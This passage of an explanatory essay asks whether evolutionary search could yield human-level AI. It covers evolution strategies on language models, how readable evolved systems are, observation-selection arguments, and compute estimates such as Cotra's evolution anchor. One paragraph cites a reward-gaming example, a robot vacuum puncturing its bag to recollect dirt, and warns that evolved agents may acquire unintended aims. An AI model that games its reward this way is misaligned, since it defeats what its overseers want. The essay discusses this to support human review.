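Evolution strategies are more relevant to the question of routes because they can adjust a network's own parameters. Until 2025, researchers had mostly used them on networks with at most a few million parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied them to all the parameters of language models with up to eight billion. The models played Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can be combined as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The fitness function was a reward for the whole answer, and each round tested only 30 altered copies of the model.

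| Model | Before | Best gradient-based result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues found that the evolution strategy outperformed gradient-based methods on the Countdown task for all seven models they tested, even though they tuned the gradient-based methods for each model and used the same evolution settings for all of them. Countdown is a narrow task with easily checked answers, so the advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

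Surprisingly, 30 copies are enough for billions of parameters. This is probably because the models had already learned language and arithmetic by gradient descent, so many small changes to their parameters would improve their answers. Evolutionary search is much harder when it starts from random parameters.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) started from random parameters using EGGROLL, a method that makes very large populations practical. Most of a network's parameters form large tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an ordinary evolution strategy needs about 16.8 million random numbers per candidate. In its simplest form, EGGROLL generates one number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in total, and multiplies the row and column numbers at each position to get the change there. This limits each candidate's change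 to a simple pattern, but adding the changes from many candidates produces a more complex one. For models with a billion parameters, EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster.

With this method Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model that uses only 8-bit whole numbers, which ordinary gradient descent cannot handle directly. The fitness function measured how well the model predicted the next character of a text. The population ranged from 2 to 1,048,576, while the largest in Salimans and colleagues' experiments had been 1,440. The best model predicted text better than a transformer trained by gradient descent, needing 3.40 bits to encode each character against the transformer's 3.58. However, the two networks had different designs, and the transformer learned by a plain form of gradient descent that developers of language models rarely use. Large language models have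 needed less than one bit per character on similar text for years. The experiment shows that evolution can train a language model from random parameters, but so far only a very weak one.

Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, as a network grows, the update made by evolution strategies approaches the true gradient if the random noise is small enough, under fairly mild assumptions about the score. If a network has *d* parameters and each changes by random noise of size σ, the total length of the random step is about σ√*d*. The result holds when this length shrinks towards zero as *d* grows. For a billion parameters, σ would have to be well below 0.00003. With larger noise, the update can become unstable.

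Given the theorem, evolution strategies seem to be more a way of doing gradient descent than a rival to it, and they seem useful mainly where backpropagation does not work, as with whole-number networks.

### Route or component

The systems differ most in what the search had to work with.

| System | What the search changed | Starting point | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avida | Short self-copying programs | Hand-written copying program | Random changes |
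| Atari experiments | Parameters of small networks | Random parameters | Random noise |
| AutoML-Zero | Learning algorithms | Empty programs | Random changes |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs of up to hundreds of lines | Working program | Language models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* | Code around a language model | Simple agent with a trained model | Language models |
| Yu and colleagues' optimisers | Code of an optimiser | Complete simple project | Language model |
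| Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuning | All parameters of a language model | Trained model | Random noise |
| EGGROLL's language model | Parameters of a small network | Random parameters | Random noise |

In all of them, people also chose the fitness function or the rules of the world that replaced it. Removing what the search added, as with the junk-mail filters, gives a rough idea of how much evolution contributed. Without those additions, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent still solves 20 per cent of its tasks and Qiu and colleagues' largest Llama model can still hold a conversation, but EGGROLL's language model would produce gibberish. Only the Atari networks, AutoML-Zero and EGGROLL's model got nearly all their competence from evolution, and all three are small.

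AlphaEvolve's programs are nontrivial by Yampolskiy's standard of an hour's work, but they do not refute him, because he asked for evolution from scratch. Better mutations could in principle count as part of the evolutionary method, since natural evolution also improved its own source of variation. But in these experiments, the improvement in mutations came from gradient descent on human text, not from evolution.

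### Whether people can understand what evolves

If an evolutionary search did produce human-level AI, its makers might not understand it. The investor Steve Jurvetson argued this in MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006), which contrasts designed systems with evolved ones. Designed systems are predictable and efficient, and people understand their parts well enough to reuse them elsewhere, but they break easily and "have conquered only simple problems so far". Evolved systems are robust and can become very complex, but they suffer from what Jurvetson calls "subsystem inscrutability". The people who ran the process may know exactly how it works without knowing how its product works, so they cannot easily redesign a part or move it into another system. Jurvetson expected an evolved AI to be an alien intelligence that might take as much effort to explain as the human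 brain.

IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion nine years earlier, so "simple" is accurate only if it means problems that people can specify exactly. The claims about evolved systems are easier to test. Jurvetson's example is a number-sorting program that the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved. Jurvetson writes that its code was inscrutable but worked well, and that taking it apart would have taught Hillis little about evolved systems in general. Hillis did examine such programs, and wrote in *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998) that he had no simpler explanation of them than their instructions.

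But people can check a sorting program that they do not understand. In the version Hillis published in 1990, the candidates were fixed sequences of comparisons for sorting 16 numbers, and the best used 61 comparisons, one more than the best known design. Such a sequence sorts every list correctly if it sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones, and a computer can quickly try all 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, of those. No such test exists for a general intelligence, so not understanding the program would matter more.

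In 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one, using a chip whose connections a computer can rewrite. The search changed the 1,800 bits that set the connections in a corner of the chip, and tested 50 candidates on the real hardware in each of about 5,000 generations. The final circuit worked almost perfectly without a clock, which a human designer would normally use to time the signals. Some of its cells had no visible connection to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. Later analysis explained much of its behaviour but not all.

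Thompson's circuit supports Jurvetson's claim that evolved systems are opaque, but contradicts his claim that they are robust. It relied on physical details of one part of one chip, and worked less well in another part of the same chip or outside the range of temperatures it had evolved in. Natural organisms are robust partly because they evolved in varied conditions. Artificially evolved systems lack this advantage unless the search tests them in varied conditions too.

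AlphaEvolve's products are often easy to read. Its rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines gives each machine the score

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would take and *m* is the share of its free memory. Suppose that a job needs two processors and two units of memory. A machine with ten of each free scores −2.4, and one with four processors and ten units of memory scores −3.6, so the first gets the job. The second would have been left with two processors and eight units of memory, which would probably go to waste once the processors ran out. Anyone who knows some algebra can see that the rule prefers machines with plenty of room and balanced use. Google chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers can understand, predict and debug it.

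Evolved systems are not always opaque. AlphaEvolve's code is readable because language models wrote the changes in the style of human programmers, often with comments. Selection favours clarity only if the score includes it, and AlphaEvolve lets users include it by having a language model grade how simple a program is. Readable code can still be hard to explain. A reader can follow every line that AlphaEvolve added to its matrix search without knowing why that particular mixture of noise and penalties works.

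Understanding a program can also help people control it. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and discovers that it can puncture its bag and collect the same dirt again. The risk is greater in open-ended search, because the score is often only indirectly related to what the researchers want, and the evolved agents may acquire aims that match neither. If the code is readable, a reviewer may notice such a trick before anyone uses the program.

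A neural network's parameters offer no such chance, whether evolution or gradient descent set them. Jurvetson himself counted neural network training as an imitation of evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent combines both kinds of system. A reviewer can read the complete history of its Python code change by change, but its decisions come from a language model with billions of parameters that nobody can read in this way.

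## What natural evolution shows, and what repeating it would cost

Natural selection produced the human brain without a hand-written program to improve or a trained language model to suggest changes. No other search has reached human-level intelligence. People cite this as evidence that machines could be as capable as people, and use it to estimate roughly how much computation it would take to evolve such a machine.

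### Chalmers's argument and its two versions

Chalmers states the argument with two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.

He concludes that there will be human-level AI within centuries, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest stops the work. He thinks the second premise is plausible because evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to do the same thing much faster. For a similar reason, Turing expected his experimenter to outpace natural selection.

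A critic could object that evolution had supernatural help, a history too complex to repeat or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers therefore adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise more plausible, but anyone who suspects extraordinary luck will now reject the first. The new wording clarifies where luck matters in the argument, but it isn't evidence that evolution involved little luck.

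Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that people often conflate. Both assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it did not take extraordinary luck. The argument from problem difficulty is that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, the problem is not extremely difficult for engineers, who will therefore probably solve it by some method. The more specific argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all the selection that led to human intelligence, so running evolution on them will give comparable results.

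The argument from problem difficulty depends on how good engineers are compared with evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence about this has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of AI research. They add that someone with enough confidence in AI researchers would not need the argument, because researchers that clever could solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms does not depend on such confidence, but running the algorithms would take a great deal of computing power.

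Hans Moravec compared the situation to the history of flight, in which birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. The comparison fits the argument from problem difficulty, since people designed aeroplanes rather than evolving them. But flight evolved separately in each of those groups, while human-level intelligence has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows. Also, only an intelligent species can ask how it evolved, so any species that asks will find that intelligence evolved at least once, however unlikely that was.

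### Why human existence is weak evidence

Every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligent life on its own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only planets that produced intelligent beings have anyone on them to ask how intelligence evolved.

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads to them from the first nervous systems, so human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so human-level intelligence develops on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. People on such a planet would still see that evolution had produced intelligence there, just as people in the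 first scenario would.

This deliberately extreme example works only if the universe is much larger than the part we can observe, which contains very roughly 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> stars. If there were nothing beyond that part, Hard Intelligence would make it practically certain that intelligent life evolved nowhere, so our existence would be strong evidence against it. The scenario remains possible because the universe is infinite in some cosmological theories. Much less extreme versions would also make evolution hard to repeat. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million million, the observable universe could contain plenty of civilisations, but an engineer who wanted to repeat evolution would have to simulate about a million million planets.

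### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms, and have to work out how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

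The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you might have found yourself in. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. So finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning the number exactly cancels this advantage.

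| Rule | Heads to tails, before you see the number | Heads to tails, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| SSA with SIA | 1 to 100 | 1 to 1 |

SIA strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. There would be about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets with observers like us under Non-hard Intelligence as under Hard Intelligence, so SIA multiplies the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence by the same factor. Even biological evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would hardly reduce that advantage.

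SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, however. If intelligence usually arose early in a planet's history, few civilisations would be on a planet 4.5 billion years old. People also see no sign of aliens, who might have colonised the Earth first if intelligence were common. SIA is compatible with their absence if the obstacle comes after intelligence evolves, for example if civilisations tend to destroy themselves or nobody can travel between stars. SIA practically rules out intelligence being so rare that hardly anybody exists.

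This is a very strong conclusion to draw from one's existence alone, and SIA has stranger consequences. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it is real. Shulman and Bostrom think defenders of SIA can accept such results, and for them the premise that the evolution of intelligence was non-hard is secure. People who want their view of evolution to depend more on biology need another approach.

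Under SSA alone, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the success of evolution on Earth does not distinguish the two scenarios, because everyone in the class sees the same success. Other facts about evolution can still be informative. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, since people could have existed even if it had never evolved. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, one that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of planets like ours and the other that it evolves on 100 per cent. Finding it on Earth makes the second a hundred times as likely as the first. Learning how hard intelligence is to evolve therefore requires looking at animals that are not our ancestors and at when evolutionary steps occurred.

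### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny, worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they have good memories, signal to each other visually and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from us about 100 million years ago and may be comparable to the great apes in tool use and recognising themselves in a mirror.

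Nothing about the selection effect guarantees that observers will have clever neighbours on distant branches of the family tree. So these cases are real evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to learning, memory and tool use without extraordinary luck. Shulman's slides for a talk, hosted by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, list three possibilities that remain:

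- Human-level intelligence also evolves fairly easily.
- The step from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to a person is a hard one.
- The common ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

A trait that evolved in many lineages may still have depended on a lucky development in their common ancestor. Eyes, for example, evolved many times and look very different, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins and on some shared regulatory genes that the common ancestor already had. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. This is less of a problem for AI developers, because software models of single neurons already predict much of what real neurons do, though they may miss something important.

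The second possibility, that an octopus's intelligence depends on methods that cannot be scaled up, is a bigger problem. Its methods may be like those of a chess program, which are little use for anything else. No other living species has reached human level. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to get there usually prevents others from following, because it takes over the role of dominant tool-user. People have caused mass extinctions, and the species most closely related to us are all gone. If they are right, no other species would be at human level today even if that level were easy to evolve. But we would still lack the evidence that a second such species would provide.

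### What the timing shows

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence is probably rare, based on how late people appeared. By his figures, human beings took about 5 billion years to appear, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion in all. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the life of a star, so the average time needed to evolve intelligence could be far shorter than the Sun's lifetime, about equal to it, or far longer. If it were far shorter, people should have appeared much earlier. If it were about equal, that would be a coincidence. If it were far longer, almost no planets would produce intelligence in time, and the few that did would mostly do so late, as ours did.

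Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through a small number of "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the planet has. When there are *n* of these steps, the chance that all of them happen by time *t* is proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019), a paper on where in the possible range of universes life should be common, writes this chance as

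(*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *T* is a very long time that depends on how hard the steps are. If we consider only planets that succeed before their habitable period *t*<sub>0</sub> ends, *T* cancels out, and the share that had succeeded by an earlier time *t*<sub>e</sub> is (*t*<sub>e</sub>/*t*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>.

More recent estimates suggest the Earth will remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years. If the whole habitable period is 5.5 billion years, 80 per cent of it has passed. With seven hard steps, 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would have succeeded as early as ours did. With twenty steps it would be about 1 per cent, and with a hundred about one in 5 billion. So there were probably fewer than ten hard steps, and certainly not hundreds.

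The timing is almost no guide to how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which somebody has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes a hundredth of an hour on average and the hardest takes a hundred hours. Nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time, typically 0.2 or 0.3 hours each. Replacing one of them with a lock that takes a million years on average would make success far rarer, but the times in successful attempts would look the same.

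The model is more useful for estimating when the hard steps happened. If the final hard step has just happened, each of the others is equally likely to have happened at any point in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that a particular one happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is then about 1 in 730. With four hard steps in all, the chance that any of the other three happened in that period is about 0.4 per cent. So at most one hard step lies between apes and people, but that one could be extremely hard. Carter suspected there was such a step, and his two original candidates for hard steps were the origin of the genetic code and a last breakthrough in the development of the brain.

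The model can also miss another kind of bad luck. Suppose nervous systems appear quickly on most planets, but the first design becomes dominant and few designs can be extended to human level. Most planets would then never reach human-level intelligence, and the timing on the planets that did would not show how rare they were. Human engineers can also get stuck on a poor design, but they can start again more easily.

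### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question Carter's reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025. They argue that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason for thinking each of these improbable is that it seems to have happened only once. Image-forming eyes, by contrast, evolved perhaps 40 times and are not generally considered a hard step.

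Mills and colleagues give two other reasons why an event might appear to have happened only once. The first successful group may block later ones, either by taking the resources or by changing the planet. For example, oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the chemical conditions in which life first arose, so life could not easily start again. The event may also have happened several times and left no trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* took in photosynthetic bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants, which did so more than a billion years ago. Only three such species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would think that the event had happened only once.

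To explain why humans appeared so late, Mills and colleagues propose that each development had to wait until the environment was suitable, for instance until the air had enough oxygen, and then followed fairly quickly. Humans would then be late because the Earth took a long time to become habitable for them. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

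They also doubt that human intelligence is as special as Carter assumed, because other animals also use tools, solve problems and learn from each other. Other human-like species may have evolved and then lost out to ours. Neanderthals are the obvious candidates, but they shared nearly all of our evolutionary history, including any luck in it, so they are much weaker evidence than an intelligent octopus would be.

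Robin Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a blog post that he updated after the journal version appeared. He grants that any single step might have had to wait for the right conditions. But the intervals between the major steps are similar in length to one another, to the time life took to appear and to the time the Earth has left. He argues that hard steps would explain this similarity, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. He also asks why the universe looks empty. If intelligence arises easily, something must later stop nearly all civilisations from spreading, and Mills and colleagues do not suggest what.

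The even spacing is less impressive than Hanson makes it sound. Mills and colleagues put the average interval at 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. The hard-steps model predicts that the intervals have equal averages but vary a lot on any one planet. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the standard deviation should be around 0.8 billion, so the real intervals are, if anything, more regular than the model predicts. But there are few intervals, and people picked the candidate steps with hindsight, so the spacing is weak evidence for or against the model. Hanson's point about the empty universe is harder to dismiss, though it does not show which step was the hard one.

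The answer matters less for AI than for astronomy. If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligence was not very hard to evolve, and the premise holds. If Hanson is right, the luck may have been in the origin of life, photosynthesis or complex cells, none of which a programmer has to reproduce. The premise is seriously doubtful only if brains needed extraordinary luck to develop. Octopuses and crows are evidence that most of that development did not, but there is no comparable evidence for the last part, the step to human-level intelligence.

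### The price of running it again

Even if evolution did not need extraordinary luck, the argument from evolutionary algorithms still depends on computers being able to do as much selection as nature did. In 2004, the computer scientist Eric Baum estimated that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have ever lived. Most were bacteria and similar cells, which an engineer can probably ignore, because computers run on electricity and don't have to evolve a metabolism first.

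Shulman and Bostrom therefore count only nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects in the world. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10<sup>5</sup>, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10<sup>25</sup>. Before farming, there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons between them, at most a ten-millionth of the total.

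The next input is the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 1.2 million. A model that divides the neuron into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than Hodgkin–Huxley. A model that treats groups of neurons as units could take 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the very simple model, or as little as 1 FLOP per neuron.

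To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than nature:

10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>9</sup> × 1 FLOP/s = 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP/s

10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s = 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. The high end agrees with their inputs, but the low end is a thousand times too small and should be 10<sup>34</sup>. To get 10<sup>31</sup>, simulating each neuron would have to take only one operation every 17 minutes, and nothing in their text supports this. The correction strengthens their conclusion. They compared the range with Japan's K computer, at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and with a trend in which ordinary computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, getting from the K computer to 10<sup>31</sup> would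 take about 100 years, and getting to 10<sup>34</sup> about 120.

Developers today usually measure a training run by its total computation rather than its speed. One year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the corrected range is 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP.

Ajeya Cotra reached a similar total in 2020, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on when AI might transform the world. Epoch AI, a research institute that published a guide to the report, describes its basic approach as treating computation as the main bottleneck. One of the report's six estimates of the computation needed is the "evolution anchor", the amount that all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation:

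10<sup>16</sup> seconds × 10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s each = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

Cotra's typical animal is a nematode, a tiny worm with very few neurons. Shulman and Bostrom counted insects instead, but both estimates come to about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s for all the brains alive at one time, with the neuron model that needs the least computation. This is why her total is so close to the corrected low end. The printed low end is about 300 times lower than her total.

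Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 per cent and relied more on estimates based on neural networks. The anchor assumes that people's methods are about as efficient as natural selection, so it works best as a rough upper limit. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), she said that her model's estimate of the computation needed ranges over about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

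### How long the gap would last

The largest published estimate for a single training run is about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Cotra's anchor, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, is 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> times larger. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on how her report has held up, uses Epoch AI's data to show that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year. (The essay gives the evolution anchor as 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP, which is not Cotra's figure.) At that rate, the gap to 10<sup>41</sup> would close in about 26 years, and the gaps to Shulman and Bostrom's totals would close as follows.

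| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP | Years at 3.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 27 |
| Simple | 1,000 | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> | 32 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> | 38 |
| Many compartments | 12 billion | 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> | 45 |

Because the growth is exponential, multiplying the computation the simulation needs by ten billion adds only 18 years. The same essay also gives a faster rate of 10.7 times a year, which includes improvements in training methods and would reach Cotra's anchor in 14 years. But those improvements reduce the computation needed to train neural networks, not the computation needed to simulate a fixed number of neurons for a billion years, so the slower rate is the right one for a literal rerun.

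Even the slower rate is very unlikely to last that long. Much of the recent growth came from companies spending more money and training for longer, and neither spending nor training time can increase by a large factor every year for decades. If growth came from better hardware alone, at the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, closing the gap to 10<sup>41</sup> would take 96 years. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, warns in its textbook that physical, thermodynamic or economic limits will end such trends at some point.

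Today's best AI chips perform very roughly 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, so 10<sup>41</sup> operations would take about 10<sup>29</sup> joules. The world generates about 10<sup>20</sup> joules of electricity a year, so the run would use about a billion years' worth. With chips a million times more efficient, it would still use about a thousand years' worth.

### What would make it cheaper

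Natural selection had no goal of producing intelligence, so an engineer with that goal could avoid much of its waste. A bigger brain needs more energy and takes longer to mature, so a cleverer animal may well leave fewer offspring. In a very dangerous environment, most animals die before learning does them much good. Immune systems and parasites keep evolving in response to each other, which does not make animals smarter. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, use a series of gradually harder tests to make the fitness landscape smoother, and leave out parasites.

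Shulman and Bostrom think that this would save many orders of magnitude, but that for all anyone knows the number could be 5, 10 or 25. The difference decides whether the argument succeeds. Starting from the corrected low end, the savings would leave the following:

| Saving | Computation left | Compared with a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP | 6 billion times larger |
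| 10 orders | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP | 60,000 times larger |
| 25 orders | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | far smaller |

A laptop that performs 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s could do the last of these in about eight hours. Researchers have used far more computation than that on evolutionary search without producing anything like a person, so the model that needs the least computation and the largest saving cannot both be right, at least not with any method that people have tried. At the high end, saving 25 orders of magnitude would leave about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, close to the largest training run. Reaching that size from the low end would require saving about 15 orders of magnitude. That is possible, but although nature's inefficiencies have been listed, nobody has shown how to avoid enough of them to save that much.

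Testing a candidate might also take less computation than simulating a lifetime of its brain activity. A few minutes of well-chosen problems could reveal as much about it as years in the wild. The reduction will be smaller if each candidate first has to develop and learn.

### What would make it more expensive

The totals so far cover only brains. Sempere objects that Cotra leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world they react to, just as simulating AlphaGo would require a Go board as well as a neural network. He is unsure how detailed the world would have to be. The video game *Minecraft* needs about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, so running one copy for Cotra's 10<sup>16</sup> seconds would add 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Running a weather-forecasting supercomputer of 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the same time would add 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. Both are negligible next to 10<sup>41</sup>.

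These figures assume that all the animals share one world of fixed size. Each of Cotra's 10<sup>21</sup> worms performs only 10,000 FLOP/s, so if simulating each worm's surroundings takes more than that, simulating the world takes more computation than simulating the brains. Giving every worm its own *Minecraft* would take 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP, 50 million times the anchor. Testing robots in the real world would avoid this problem, but robots cannot run faster than real time, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important stages of evolution with them might take millions of years.

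*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the published criticisms of Cotra's figure. One critic, Jennifer Lin, says that besides a complex environment, repeating evolution would require a space of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution explored, and simulated bodies with senses and limbs to connect the brains to the world. Two other critics estimated that simulating the whole Earth would take 10<sup>45</sup> and 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP, with the higher figure covering a simulation of every molecule.

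The figure of 10<sup>45</sup> comes from dividing the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun by the theoretical minimum energy per computing step. It looks much too low, because a billion years of sunlight amounts to about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> joules and erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, which gives about 10<sup>54</sup> steps. Ahuja and Schmidt use the efficiency of the human body instead of the theoretical minimum and get an upper limit of about 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, slightly below Cotra's anchor. But the same sunlight would give 5 × 10<sup>46</sup> FLOP if a body uses 100 watts and its brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Their limit is therefore no reason to lower the anchor, unless there is a good reason to leave out nearly all of the sunlight.

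Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a faithful copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial world that rewarded abstract reasoning could need less computing and work better than one that rewarded fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. If they are right, the computing needed to simulate a whole planet is irrelevant. But nobody knows how simple a world can be and still lead to general intelligence, and researchers would have to design that world, which natural evolution did not require.

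Repeating evolution could also take more compute if evolving intelligence required luck. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate that correcting for the observation selection effect might add up to six orders of magnitude, which would bring Cotra's anchor to 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. That is the compute needed to simulate a million planets to get one success. If evolution needed much more luck than that, no computer would be large enough to repeat it.

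### What the argument leaves open

Evolution shows, at most, that a physical system can have human-level intelligence and that a process without foresight can find such a system. This conclusion doesn't depend on SSA, SIA or the number of hard steps, because a single success is enough to establish it.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms currently fails to show that people can build human-level AI soon, because there isn't enough computing power, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that efficiency gains can make up the shortfall. They think the argument from problem difficulty is stronger. Its premise about evolution has strong support under SIA and perhaps moderate support under SSA, mainly from the clever animals and the small number of recent hard steps. But the argument also needs the premise that a problem evolution could solve is not extremely difficult for engineers.

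That premise is more plausible for some methods than for others. Evolution produced the brain by trying variants and keeping what worked, without needing a description that anyone could understand. Its success is therefore some evidence that a search can find a design for intelligence, but hardly any that a person could write one down. Evolution also left a working brain that people can study and perhaps copy. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument does not show how human-level AI will first be achieved.

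Natural evolution gives no special support to using mutation and selection on a computer either. Evolution produced animals that learn, and most of what an adult knows comes from learning rather than from genes. An engineer who already had a good learning method would only need to run it, without repeating the search that produced it.

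## Gradient descent as a third route

Gradient descent is a learning method that already works. Engineers write a fairly short program, and running it produces a very long list of numbers that encode most of the system's abilities.

### What people write

The developers of a language model write an architecture, a training objective and an update rule. The architecture specifies the sequence of calculations but not the values of the parameters. The training objective is a formula for the model's error. In the first stage of training, the error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the word that came next in some text. The error is 1.39 if the model gave that word a probability of 1 in 4, and 0.69 if it gave it 1 in 2.

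The update rule is

new θ = θ − η∇*L*(θ).

Here θ is the list of parameters, *L* is the average error over a batch of examples, and η is the step size. ∇*L* is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the error would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Because of the minus sign, every parameter moves in the direction that lowers the error. The computer repeats this many thousands of times with new examples. Developers usually refine the rule by keeping running averages of the slopes, but the principle is the same.

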